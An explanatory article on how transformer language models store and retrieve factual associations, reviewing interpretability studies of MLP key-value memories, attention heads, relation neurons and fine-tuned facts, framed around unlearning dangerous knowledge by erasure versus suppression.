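# Removing Dangerous Facts from Language Models: Shared Retrieval Machinery and Stored Content

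## How does a language model store and recall a fact?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the knowledge to remove may be private data, copyrighted text, or facts that could help someone do serious harm, for instance in biology, chemistry or computer security. Developers could retrain the model from scratch on cleaned data, but that costs about as much as the first training. With unlearning, they try to get the same result by adjusting the finished model.

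Any method for removing a fact from a language model has to change something inside the model, and the choice of what to change matters. A language model contains weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. These weights hold both whatever the model can recall about Paris or penicillin and the means of retrieving it, with no separate list of facts from which a developer could delete an entry.

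The simplest kind of fact has three parts. In "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris" is the subject, "is the capital of" is the relation and "France" is the attribute. An experimenter gives the model the subject and the relation and checks whether it produces the attribute as the next word. Most experiments on recall use facts of this form, many of them from CounterFact, a set of prompts that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. The format is convenient, but it leaves out procedures and know-how, which make up a good part of what people would want to remove from a model.

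### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work on recall, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

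No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each one computes an update and adds it on. Researchers call the running vector at a token's position the residual stream, and it follows a simple rule:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the vector at the final position and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

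The two outputs in the rule come from the two kinds of component in a layer, attention and the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP processes each position separately, so information from the start of a sentence can reach the end only through attention. If the model outputs "France" after "Paris is the capital of", some head must have carried information from "Paris" towards "of". Experimenters can find the layers where this happened by cutting the connection at different layers.

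Because each layer only adds to the vector, researchers can also take the vector from a middle layer and score it against the vocabulary as if it came from the last layer. This gives a list of the highest-scoring tokens. The method is approximate and least reliable in the early layers, but several of the findings below depend on it.

### Keys, coefficients and values

MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed interpreting each MLP neuron as a key and a value, both vectors of weights. The key determines which input patterns activate the neuron, and the value is the vector that the neuron then adds to the residual stream.

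For an input vector x, the neuron takes the dot product of x with its key, a number that grows as the two vectors line up. A simple function f follows, for example one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's coefficient, which measures how strongly the input matches the key. The output of the whole layer is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its coefficient:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ)

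Here kᵢ, mᵢ and vᵢ are the key, coefficient and value of neuron i. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula with two constant terms, one inside f and one added to the output. The number of neurons, n, is typically four times the length of the residual stream vector.

The formula restates what an MLP computes, so it must be correct, but only experiments can show whether the keys and values mean anything to a person. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and collected the 25 text fragments with the highest coefficients for each key. Graduate students who looked for what the fragments had in common found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in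 the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

Values proved harder to interpret. In the first ten layers, the token that a value promoted most was almost never the one that followed the key's best-matching fragment. From layer 11, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected from random guessing. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked for broad themes instead of exact next words. Annotators read the 30 tokens that each sampled value promoted most and marked those that shared a concept. In a small GPT-2 model, they marked 37 percent of the tokens, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. One value, for example, raised the probability of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" together. A value always promotes the same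 tokens, and the coefficient sets how strongly it does so for a given input.

An MLP layer usually adds a blend of many neurons' values to the residual stream, so it would be wrong to picture one neuron per fact. In the 2020 experiments, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from the top-ranked token of every individual value.

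### Three stages of recall

The key-value view describes a single layer at a single position, so it does not explain where in the stack a fact enters the residual stream or how the answer gets from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied both questions in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They kept only the CounterFact prompts that each model already completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their account covers only successful recall.

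On this account, recall has three stages. First, during subject enrichment, which some researchers call fact lookup, MLPs in the early and middle layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Next, information about the relation reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, during attribute extraction, later layers select the attribute that fits the relation and copy it to the last position, mostly through attention heads, and the model makes its prediction there. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model first retrieves many attributes of Beats Music and selects "Apple" only in the later layers.

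Information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject's tokens over a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window up through the model. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and this drop came from earlier layers.

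Part of the 60 percent drop occurs because GPT-style models depend heavily on the first token in the text, which in many prompts belongs to the subject. When the experimenters left the first position connected, the largest drop was 40 percent, but the order of events stayed the same.

To measure subject enrichment, the team scored the vector at the subject's last token against the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 percent. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The team then set either the MLP or the attention outputs to zero over ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share by about 88 percent, while removing the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30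 percent, which suggests that the MLPs are the main source of the added attributes.

The model adds much more than it needs because no position can use information from later ones. When a sentence begins with the subject, the MLPs must enrich the subject before any information about the relation is available, so they supply many attributes instead of only the relevant one.

The experimenters counted an extraction when the token that an attention layer promoted most at the last position was the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts and 76.7 percent of the GPT-J prompts. For MLP layers, the figures were 31.3 and 41 percent. The attention heads select the answer from many candidates. Just before extraction in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked on average around 1,000th among some 50,000 vocabulary tokens in the subject's vector, and the attention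 layer moved it to first. Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the experimenters gave later attention layers an unenriched version of the subject from a lower layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

These measurements are incomplete. Nearly a third of the GPT-2 XL predictions showed no extraction by attention. Cutting attention in some layers does not undo any movement of information between positions in earlier layers. Some extraction heads also store subject–attribute pairs in their own weights, which makes it harder to separate looking a fact up from reading it out.

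### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and small by 2026 standards, so the three-stage account is now partly out of date. Later work has confirmed its outline, in which models look up facts at the subject in early layers and extract them at the end of the prompt in later layers. The evidence has gone against the simpler idea that a fact is stored in one place in the model. All the models in these tests have openly available weights, and the largest, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters.

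*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites in every language model tested: early attention and MLP layers at the subject's tokens, and middle-to-late layers at the last positions. The paper mainly studies models that also accept images. In the LLaVA models, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, only the late site is active when the subject is given as a picture. The early lookup that the underlying language model performs for a written name does not happen. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B use both sites for pictures and names alike. A plausible explanation is that lookup works only if the subject arrives early enough in a form that matches the keys of the early MLPs.

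Model families differ in which early components matter for recalling a fact. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They added noise to the fact's subject so that the model no longer gave the answer, then restored one component at a time to its clean state and measured how much of the answer's probability returned. In GPT and most Llama models, most of the recovery came from early MLPs at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention layers also recovered much of the probability, and blocking those layers damaged recall.

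Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLPs to store facts, but their results support a weaker claim. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the most influential MLP layer removed 84 percent of the restored effect, while severing the most influential attention layer removed 8 percent. They attribute the small attention figure to information taking other routes around the severed layer, which may be right. Even so, the early MLPs still contribute a lot in Qwen, with early attention helping.

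The strongest challenge to the idea that a fact has a single location comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each. To find where enrichment ends, they copied the subject's vector from one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could not enrich it further, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average, that layer was 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees well with the older account.

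Within that early stretch, however, no single layer was enough. The team fed the subject through only some of the layers, filled the others with data from a different subject, and searched for a set in which every layer was needed. Such a set contained about six layers in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a layer. It skipped at least one layer in between in a third of the Llama cases and 79 percent of the Qwen cases. For about 80 percent of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found another set, longer and deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer. They leave open whether models ever use these backup routes in normal operation. If models do, an edit that blocks the main route for a fact may leave another one open.

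In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models which continent a country belongs to and examined the vector at the last position of the prompt. They separated a request direction, which reflects the country named in the question, from the directions that reflect the continent. In Qwen-2.5-3B, reversing the request direction so that it pointed to a different country changed both the answer and the continent information that formed in later layers. In a related test, the influence of a more general request direction shrank towards the later layers, while the influence of the content persisted. These results suggest that the request for a fact and the fact itself are separable inside the model. The timing differed in other models. In Gemma, the request and content effects partly overlapped in the middle layers, and in Llama the request direction had no sustained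 effect at any stage.

Many recent models also depart from GPT-2 in their basic design. Instead of one MLP per layer they have many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Such a model is a mixture of experts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, write the output of such a layer as

MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

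where the sum runs over the k experts that the router selects, Eⱼ(x) is the output of expert j, and gⱼ is the weight that the router gives it. Each expert is itself a small MLP. The key-value formula therefore still applies inside it, with the router's weight as an extra multiplier.

Some mixture-of-experts models include a shared expert that runs for every token. Li and colleagues switched off experts in one such model, Qwen 1.5-MoE, and measured how often the right answer stayed among its top ten predictions. It did so in 3 percent of cases with only the shared expert, never with only the top routed expert, and in 82 percent with both, close to the full model's 85 percent. They infer that shared experts do general preparatory work and routed experts refine particular attributes. The results are strong evidence that neither expert is enough alone, but weaker evidence for this division of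 roles.

How narrowly a fact can be traced to particular experts varies by model. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used the same noise-and-restore approach at the last position. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the 128 experts in a layer accounted for 51 percent of that layer's restoring effect. In Mixtral-8x7B, whose router picks two of eight experts per token, the expert they identified did no better than others active in the same layer, and only the selected pair stood out. Both results concern the late part of recall, since they did not test the subject's own positions.

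Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, covered the whole prompt by using the fact that models often know a fact in one language and miss it in another. They asked the same question in up to 42 languages and compared which experts the router favoured when the answer was right and when it was wrong. This identified about 20 of around 6,000 experts per question. With those switched off, GLM-4.5-Air lost 48 percent of its previously correct answers and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 35.5 percent. With the experts for some other question switched off instead, each model lost only about 7 percent.

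That is good evidence that some experts matter far more for one question than for others. But the method works only on facts that a model gets right in some languages and wrong in others, and these are probably facts it recalls less reliably. Bandarkar and colleagues also point out that an expert can be necessary for an answer without storing the fact.

### Two invented mountains

A small example helps separate the stages. Suppose a model has learned that two fictional mountains, A and B, consist of granite and basalt respectively, and that its residual stream has only four numbers. The first is 1 where the text names Mountain A, the second is 1 where it names Mountain B, the third represents granite and the fourth represents basalt.

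An early layer's MLP has two neurons. Neuron A has the key (1, 0, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 1, 0). Neuron B has the key (0, 1, 0, 0) and the value (0, 0, 0, 1). A later layer has one extraction head. When the prompt asks for a rock type, the head attends from the last position to the subject and copies over the third and fourth numbers, whatever they are.

For the prompt "Mountain A consists of", the vector at the subject is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with key A is 1 and with key B is 0, so the MLP adds 1 × (0, 0, 1, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 0, 1), and the subject's vector becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). The head copies the last two numbers, 1 and 0, and the model outputs "granite".

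| Prompt | Subject before the MLP | Coefficients (A, B) | Subject after the MLP | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mountain A consists of" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | granite |
| "Mountain B consists of" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | basalt |

Each mountain has its own neuron, but both depend on the same head. The head's weights contain nothing about which mountain has which rock, and the head would work equally well for a third mountain. It belongs to the retrieval machinery, the parts of a model needed to recall many unrelated facts. The two neurons are stored content, the weights (or directions in weight space) that hold a particular association. The experiments above show that real models spread a fact over several layers and many neurons, and no one has found a head in a real model as free of stored content as this one.

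Suppose the granite fact is a dangerous one that a developer wants to remove. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, here questions about the rock of Mountain A. The retain set contains examples of the knowledge to keep, here questions about Mountain B. For a real model, it would also cover many other topics.

The developer could set the value of neuron A to zero. No weight would then connect Mountain A with granite. This is erasure, which removes the content from the weights. The developer could instead alter the head so that it never attends to a position whose first number is 1. Neuron A would still add granite to the residual stream, but nothing would carry it to the last position. This is suppression, which leaves the content in the weights but prevents the model from retrieving it. Both edited models would fail on Mountain A and answer "basalt" for Mountain B,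 so someone who only asked them about the mountains could not tell them apart.

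## Which parts of recall serve many facts, and which hold only one?

In the model of the two invented mountains, disabling neuron A would make it fail on one fact, and disabling the head would make it fail on both. The same experiment works on a real model. The experimenter disables one part, asks about many unrelated facts, and counts how many answers change from right to wrong. If only one answer becomes wrong, the part probably holds stored content. If answers about mountains, singers and currencies all become wrong, the part belongs to the retrieval machinery.

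### Reading the count

Most parts of a real model fall somewhere between these two cases. A raw count can mislead because disabling almost anything in a network does some damage, so the experimenter needs a comparison. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) scores attention heads by how sensitive they are to the relation in the prompt, removes the top 10 percent, and compares the damage with that from removing each of 20 random sets of heads. Each random set has as many heads in each layer as the top-scoring set, and each random head normally contributes about as much as the head it replaces. Without this matching, an experimenter could compare influential heads with nearly idle ones and mistake a large contribution for specialisation.

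A low count can mislead too, because several parts may hold the same fact. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), a study of how models match computer names to addresses, cites earlier work on redundant neurons, where removing any one of them leaves the fact in place. In its own experiments, ranking neurons by correlation and by the effect of intervening on them picked out the same neuron in only one of five models. A neuron that is active whenever a fact comes up is therefore only a candidate until it has been tested by disabling it.

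A high count can also mislead, because some parts are necessary for almost everything a model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B that all six of its tasks share, including addition and multiple-choice questions. One behaves as an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on a token with little useful content, usually the first. Disabling such a head might well break many facts, but it would be odd to call it retrieval machinery. The test should therefore include some tasks that need no recall.

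The count also measures what recall depends on, which can differ from where the facts are stored. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied models with a separate memory made of experts and a router. Recall of single facts fell to near zero when the experimenters zeroed either the experts or the router. Zeroing the router may have left the facts in the experts.

### Attention heads

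Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, sorted attention heads by what they read and what they write. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and with short prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they calculated how much it raised the score of the right answer, and split that amount into a part read from the subject's tokens and a part read from the relation's tokens. They averaged both parts over all prompts with the same relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and mixed otherwise.

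A subject head copies out attributes of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them. A relation head raises the scores of many possible answers to the question, whatever the subject is. The right answer is the one whose score both heads raise. Suppose the model stores the facts that Mountain A consists of granite and is covered in snow. This table uses invented numbers to show what each head might add to the scores of three possible next words after "Mountain A consists of".

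| | granite | basalt | snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Neither head is enough alone, because granite ties with snow when only the subject head contributes and with basalt when only the relation head does. Real models have more contributors. Mixed heads do both jobs, and the MLPs at the last position raise the scores of whole classes of answers, much as relation heads do. Chughtai and colleagues found that most of these mechanisms cannot complete the task alone and that their sum is far more reliable. For the counting test, this means that a model can still recall a fact after losing a head that contributes to it, as long as the other contributions keep the right answer's score highest.

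Subject heads and relation heads each serve many subjects, within one or a few categories of answer. One subject head in layer 22 extracts "basketball" for subjects connected with that sport but does not extract other sports. Another, in layer 17, is more general and extracts countries, currencies and cities. A subject head can also promote an answer the prompt doesn't ask for, such as "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. Relation heads are broader still. On prompts about capital cities, they promote much the same cities whichever country the prompt names, and one head in layer 13 matters for both sports and countries.

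That last step is partly an inference, since Chughtai and colleagues defined the types by what the heads write and did not disable each one and count failures. When they overwrote the outputs of the top few relation heads, performance did not fall on average, which fits their view that these heads hardly depend on the subject. The data set was small and written by hand. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

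Relations seem to vary in how much they rely on heads of their own. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how specific a relation is from the range of answers it allows, and found that this estimate predicts how strongly the relation's features concentrate in single heads. But comparing lists of important heads is a poor substitute for removing the heads. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) points out that two relations can rely on a common mechanism even when their lists overlap little.

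Geva and colleagues found that some extraction heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J store subject–attribute pairs in their weights. An attention head multiplies its input by a matrix before writing the result. Multiplying each vocabulary token's raw vector by that matrix and scoring the output against the vocabulary gives a table of the tokens the head would promote after reading each token. For one GPT-2 XL head, the entries for "iPod" include "Apple". In 30.2 percent of the GPT-2 XL extractions and 39.3 percent of the GPT-J ones, some head had the right subject–attribute pair among its top ten entries. In GPT-2 XL, these pairs were spread over 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

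Seven GPT-2 XL heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts. Their strongest entries cover hundreds of associations across various relations. One head links Helsinki with "Finnish" and Chicago with "Illinois". Another links parts of names to nationalities, such as "Sven" with "Swedish" and "Yuan" with "Chinese".

These seven heads seem to be shared machinery, because so many unrelated prompts use them, but they also seem to store content, because their weights hold particular pairs. It would therefore be a mistake to treat heads as pure machinery and MLPs as pure storage. The evidence is limited, though. The table was computed from raw token vectors, but the heads read enriched vectors, so it only approximates what they do. Geva and colleagues counted how often each head extracted an answer, but they did not also remove the seven heads to see how many facts would fail.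 If they had, other heads might have made up for the loss.

### Neurons

An experiment on MLP neurons in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the counting test. The researchers studied two Llama-2 models from 2023, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, added four times as many prompts about other relations, and ranked every neuron by how well its average output separated the two groups. They took the top 3,000 as the neurons specific to that relation. That is about 0.4 percent of the 7B model's 835,584 MLP neurons, a total that counts the outputs of all three weight matrices in each MLP.

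They then set those neurons' outputs to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation, whose subjects had not appeared in that relation's ranking prompts. Accuracy dropped noticeably for most relations, whereas switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference on average over ten draws. Because the subjects were new, the neurons cannot simply have stored the facts used to find them; they do something for the relation as a whole.

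Even so, the models could usually still recall some of a relation's facts after neurons were switched off. Accuracy reached zero only for the country of a landmark in the 13B model. For constellations, switching off 50 neurons cut the 7B model's accuracy from 80 to 50 percent. For people's occupations, its accuracy was still about 20 percent with 50,000 neurons off. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers may depend on fewer neurons.

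They also checked whether each fact had its own small group of neurons. They took the 103 facts that survived the loss of 1,000 neurons but failed when 3,000 were off. If the extra 2,000 neurons held those facts, switching off only those 2,000 should also make them fail, but only 25 of them failed. The other 78 failed only when all 3,000 were off, which suggests that each had support from across the whole group. Disabling neurons a few at a time would miss most of this dependence.

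Switching off the neurons for one relation had little effect on other relations until roughly 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were off, after which accuracy on those relations fell too. Some spillover appeared earlier. In both models, switching off the neurons for which sport someone plays hurt questions about the person's playing position, but switching off the position neurons had little effect on questions about the sport. Switching off the constellation neurons hurt questions about which continent a landmark is on, perhaps because both involve location. The neurons for people's mothers and fathers overlapped most, with 2,053 of 3,000 in common, but those two relations also shared many subjects. Neurons that the team found with English prompts also mattered in the five other languages they tried.

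Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another. The 7B model got better at naming people's mothers when the team switched off the neurons for any one of five other relations. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country made the 7B model better at naming the landmark's continent but made the 13B model worse. The two models come from one family and learned from the same data, so a map of which neurons serve which facts in one model probably does not apply to another. Switching off 50,000 neurons for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of those neurons support text generation in general. Attention sinks pose the same problem for heads.

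Rare facts seem to be lost more easily. The team counted how often each fact's subject and attribute appear together in Dolma, a public collection of text that stood in for Llama-2's unpublished training data. Facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons were usually more common than facts that did not. The difference was statistically significant for the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not for the 7B model (p = 0.11).

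Some neurons seem to serve a single subject. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for these "entity cells" by running several prompts about the same person or thing, recording every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, and picking the neuron that responded most consistently. Suppressing that neuron made the model forget facts about that subject in particular, and activating it was often enough to steer the model towards facts about the subject.

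On the counting test, an entity cell serves far fewer facts than a relation neuron, but still more than one. The study describes these cells as access points, so the facts may be stored elsewhere. If a developer suppressed the cell for Mountain A to remove its rock type, the model would probably also lose its height and location.

### Directions in weight space

Neurons are only one way of dividing up an MLP's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided them by how widely the model uses them. They rewrote each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

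W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ

Each piece reads one input direction, vⱼ, and writes to one output direction, uᵢ. The number Cᵢⱼ sets how strongly the matrix connects the two.

To find the directions, the team ran about 20 million tokens of text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. They recorded the vectors entering each matrix and the gradients at its output, which measure how a change there would affect the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. The vⱼ are the main directions of variation in the inputs, and the uᵢ are those of the gradients. Each direction has a strength, μⱼ for the inputs and λᵢ for the gradients. The product λᵢμⱼ estimates the loss curvature of a piece, meaning how sharply the loss bends, on average over the text, as that piece changes.

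Averaging curvature over many texts separates widely used pieces of the model from narrowly used ones. Suppose one piece matters a little to every text, with a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, and another matters only to a single memorized text, with a curvature of 100 there and zero on the rest. The average is 1 for the first piece and 0.1 for the second, so the second ranks lower overall even though it is a hundred times as important on the memorized text. Earlier studies looked at one example at a time and linked memorized examples to high curvature, but when curvature is averaged over many examples, the narrowly used pieces have lower curvature than the widely used ones.

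To remove the narrow pieces, the team kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60 percent of the total and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. They chose this setting by testing different layers and thresholds on memorized text. They then compared the edited model with the original on several kinds of task.

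| Task | Score as a share of the original model's |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The gap between open-book and closed-book questions is the most useful result here. Both require the model to understand a question and produce a fact, but an open-book prompt contains the fact. The model's ability to answer open-book questions survived almost intact. Most of the loss was on closed-book questions, where the fact had to come from the weights. This is good evidence that stored content depends more on narrowly used directions than the ability to find and repeat an answer does.

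Within closed-book recall, the damage was greater for rarer relations. Accuracy moved by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city. It fell steeply on the rarest ones, dropping 78 percent from its original level for company chief executives. This trend is only approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took the ordering of relations from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data, and the ordering reflects how the model represents each relation as well as the relation's frequency. The trend agrees with the finding about rare facts in Llama-2.

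The arithmetic results were more surprising. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or calculates them with narrow but precise machinery. If it calculates them, narrow use does not always indicate a stored fact.

Removing the narrow directions in bulk is a poor way to remove a dangerous fact. Each direction may serve only a few inputs, but the edit deleted a great many, and together they supported recall in general. The edit used no forget set and could not target dangerous rare facts while sparing harmless ones. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which builds on this work, acknowledges that edits of this type cannot delete information as finely as unlearning requires.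 A developer would have to identify which narrow directions hold the dangerous fact, and curvature alone does not reveal that. Merullo and colleagues also expect that some of the suppressed text would come back with further training.

Layers 23 to 25 come well after the early and middle layers where subject enrichment mostly happens, yet editing them reduced the model's closed-book performance by 14 to 26 percent. Either these late MLPs store some facts themselves, or they help deliver facts that earlier layers retrieved.

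### Where newly learned facts go

One way to decide between these explanations is to teach a model a new fact and see which weights change. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* by fine-tuning a finished model, that is, training it further on a small set of examples. They chose facts whose consequences the model could work out. A model trained on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can often output that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although this was not in the fine-tuning examples.

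They divide the components involved into three roles. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input that the informative components respond to, and downstream components turn the stored result into the final answer, here from Tokyo to Japanese. Each role is defined by a measurement. To score a component as informative, for example, they gave the original model only that component's fine-tuned weights and measured how much the right answer gained.

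In OLMo-7b, an earlier relative of the model that Merullo and colleagues used, the main informative components for John Doe's city were MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. If the model instead learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and is asked about the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, it must first recall that the temple is in Tokyo and then use the new fact. Here the informative components were MLPs in the late layers at the last position. In both cases, late attention heads at the last position also stored some of the information.

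To test this, the team repeated the training with the weights of some layers frozen. They ranked the right answer among the possible answers, with 0 as the best rank. The table gives the average rank of the worked-out consequence.

| Frozen layers | New fact needed first (John Doe's city) | New fact needed second (Tokyo's mayor) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
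| All | 9.25 | 9.5 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly whether the first 24 layers or the last 8 were frozen. Either group of layers could therefore hold a fact well enough to answer a direct question, but each supported different consequences of the fact. Feng and colleagues conclude that when nothing is frozen, training stores the fact redundantly in both groups. The late MLPs in the curvature experiment therefore probably held facts of their own, and the counting test should include consequences as well as direct questions. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* reports a similar result for models with an addressable memory. After partial damage to the memory route, they could still recall single facts but could no longer combine two of them.

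The team's most direct evidence for shared machinery comes from an experiment with an invented rule. They assigned an animal to each of a set of cities, such as a tiger to Tokyo, and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". Anyone who "dax" Tokyo also "wug" the tiger. They trained a model on the "dax" facts and then on the matching "wug" statements. The weight change from the second phase should contain the skill of getting from a "dax" fact to its "wug" statement. They added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned a reshuffled set of "dax" facts and no "wug" statements.

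The copy could now work out the animals for its own facts, and the average rank of the right animal improved from 9.13 to 1.13. As a control, the team added the change from a model that had seen only the "wug" statements, and the rank improved only to 8.38. So a weight change can hold the skill in a form that works with facts other than the ones it came from, as retrieval machinery should. But the transplanted change also improved the average rank of the original, now incorrect, animals from 8.55 to 3.30, so the second phase had stored some specific answers along with the skill.

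The order of training mattered in this experiment. A model trained on the "wug" statements before the "dax" facts learned both but was much worse at working out the animals for new people. Feng and colleagues infer that a model builds this machinery when it is trained on the consequences of facts it has already learned. They found the same effects in models of similar size from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 families.

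Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, distinguished more finely between the routes by which a model recalls a new fact. They fine-tuned a copy of a model on 1,000 invented film facts, such as which actors appeared together, then ran the original model with the copy's weights swapped in only at chosen token positions and in chosen components. Swapping weights preserves the information that previous layers have added to the residual stream, whereas most earlier experiments erased it by overwriting the vectors there.

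The fine-tuned models recalled the new information by two routes. In one, the model enriches the first actor's name with the new information as it reads the name. In the other, it retrieves the information at the last position, just before it answers, even if the name has gone through only the original weights. In some models and sentence forms, either route alone was enough for reasonable performance. With new weights at both places, the models performed nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned copy. With new weights everywhere except those two places, the right name was almost never among their top five predictions. The route at the last position was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so results from the older models used for the three-stage account may understate it.

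Nief and colleagues then examined this late route using a second copy of the model that had learned the task but not the facts. They trained this copy on sentences of the same form, but never with the two actors in the order the test required. Language models that learn "A is B" usually fail to learn "B is A", so this copy could not answer the test questions. The team combined some of its weights with others from the copy that had learned the facts.

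Most of an attention layer's matrices determine where each head looks and what it reads, and a final output matrix determines what the layer writes to the residual stream. In Gemma and Llama 3, the matrices for looking and reading could come from the copy that knew only the task, with little loss, but the output matrix and the MLPs in the last quarter of the model had to come from the copy that knew the facts.

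Nief and colleagues point out that this differs somewhat from the earlier result of Geva and colleagues, in which blocking attention did more harm than blocking MLPs. Both findings can hold if attention supplies a general skill that recall needs, while the late MLPs and the output matrix supply the particular name. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly template sentences. When the team fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two positions mattered, but each route on its own was weaker.

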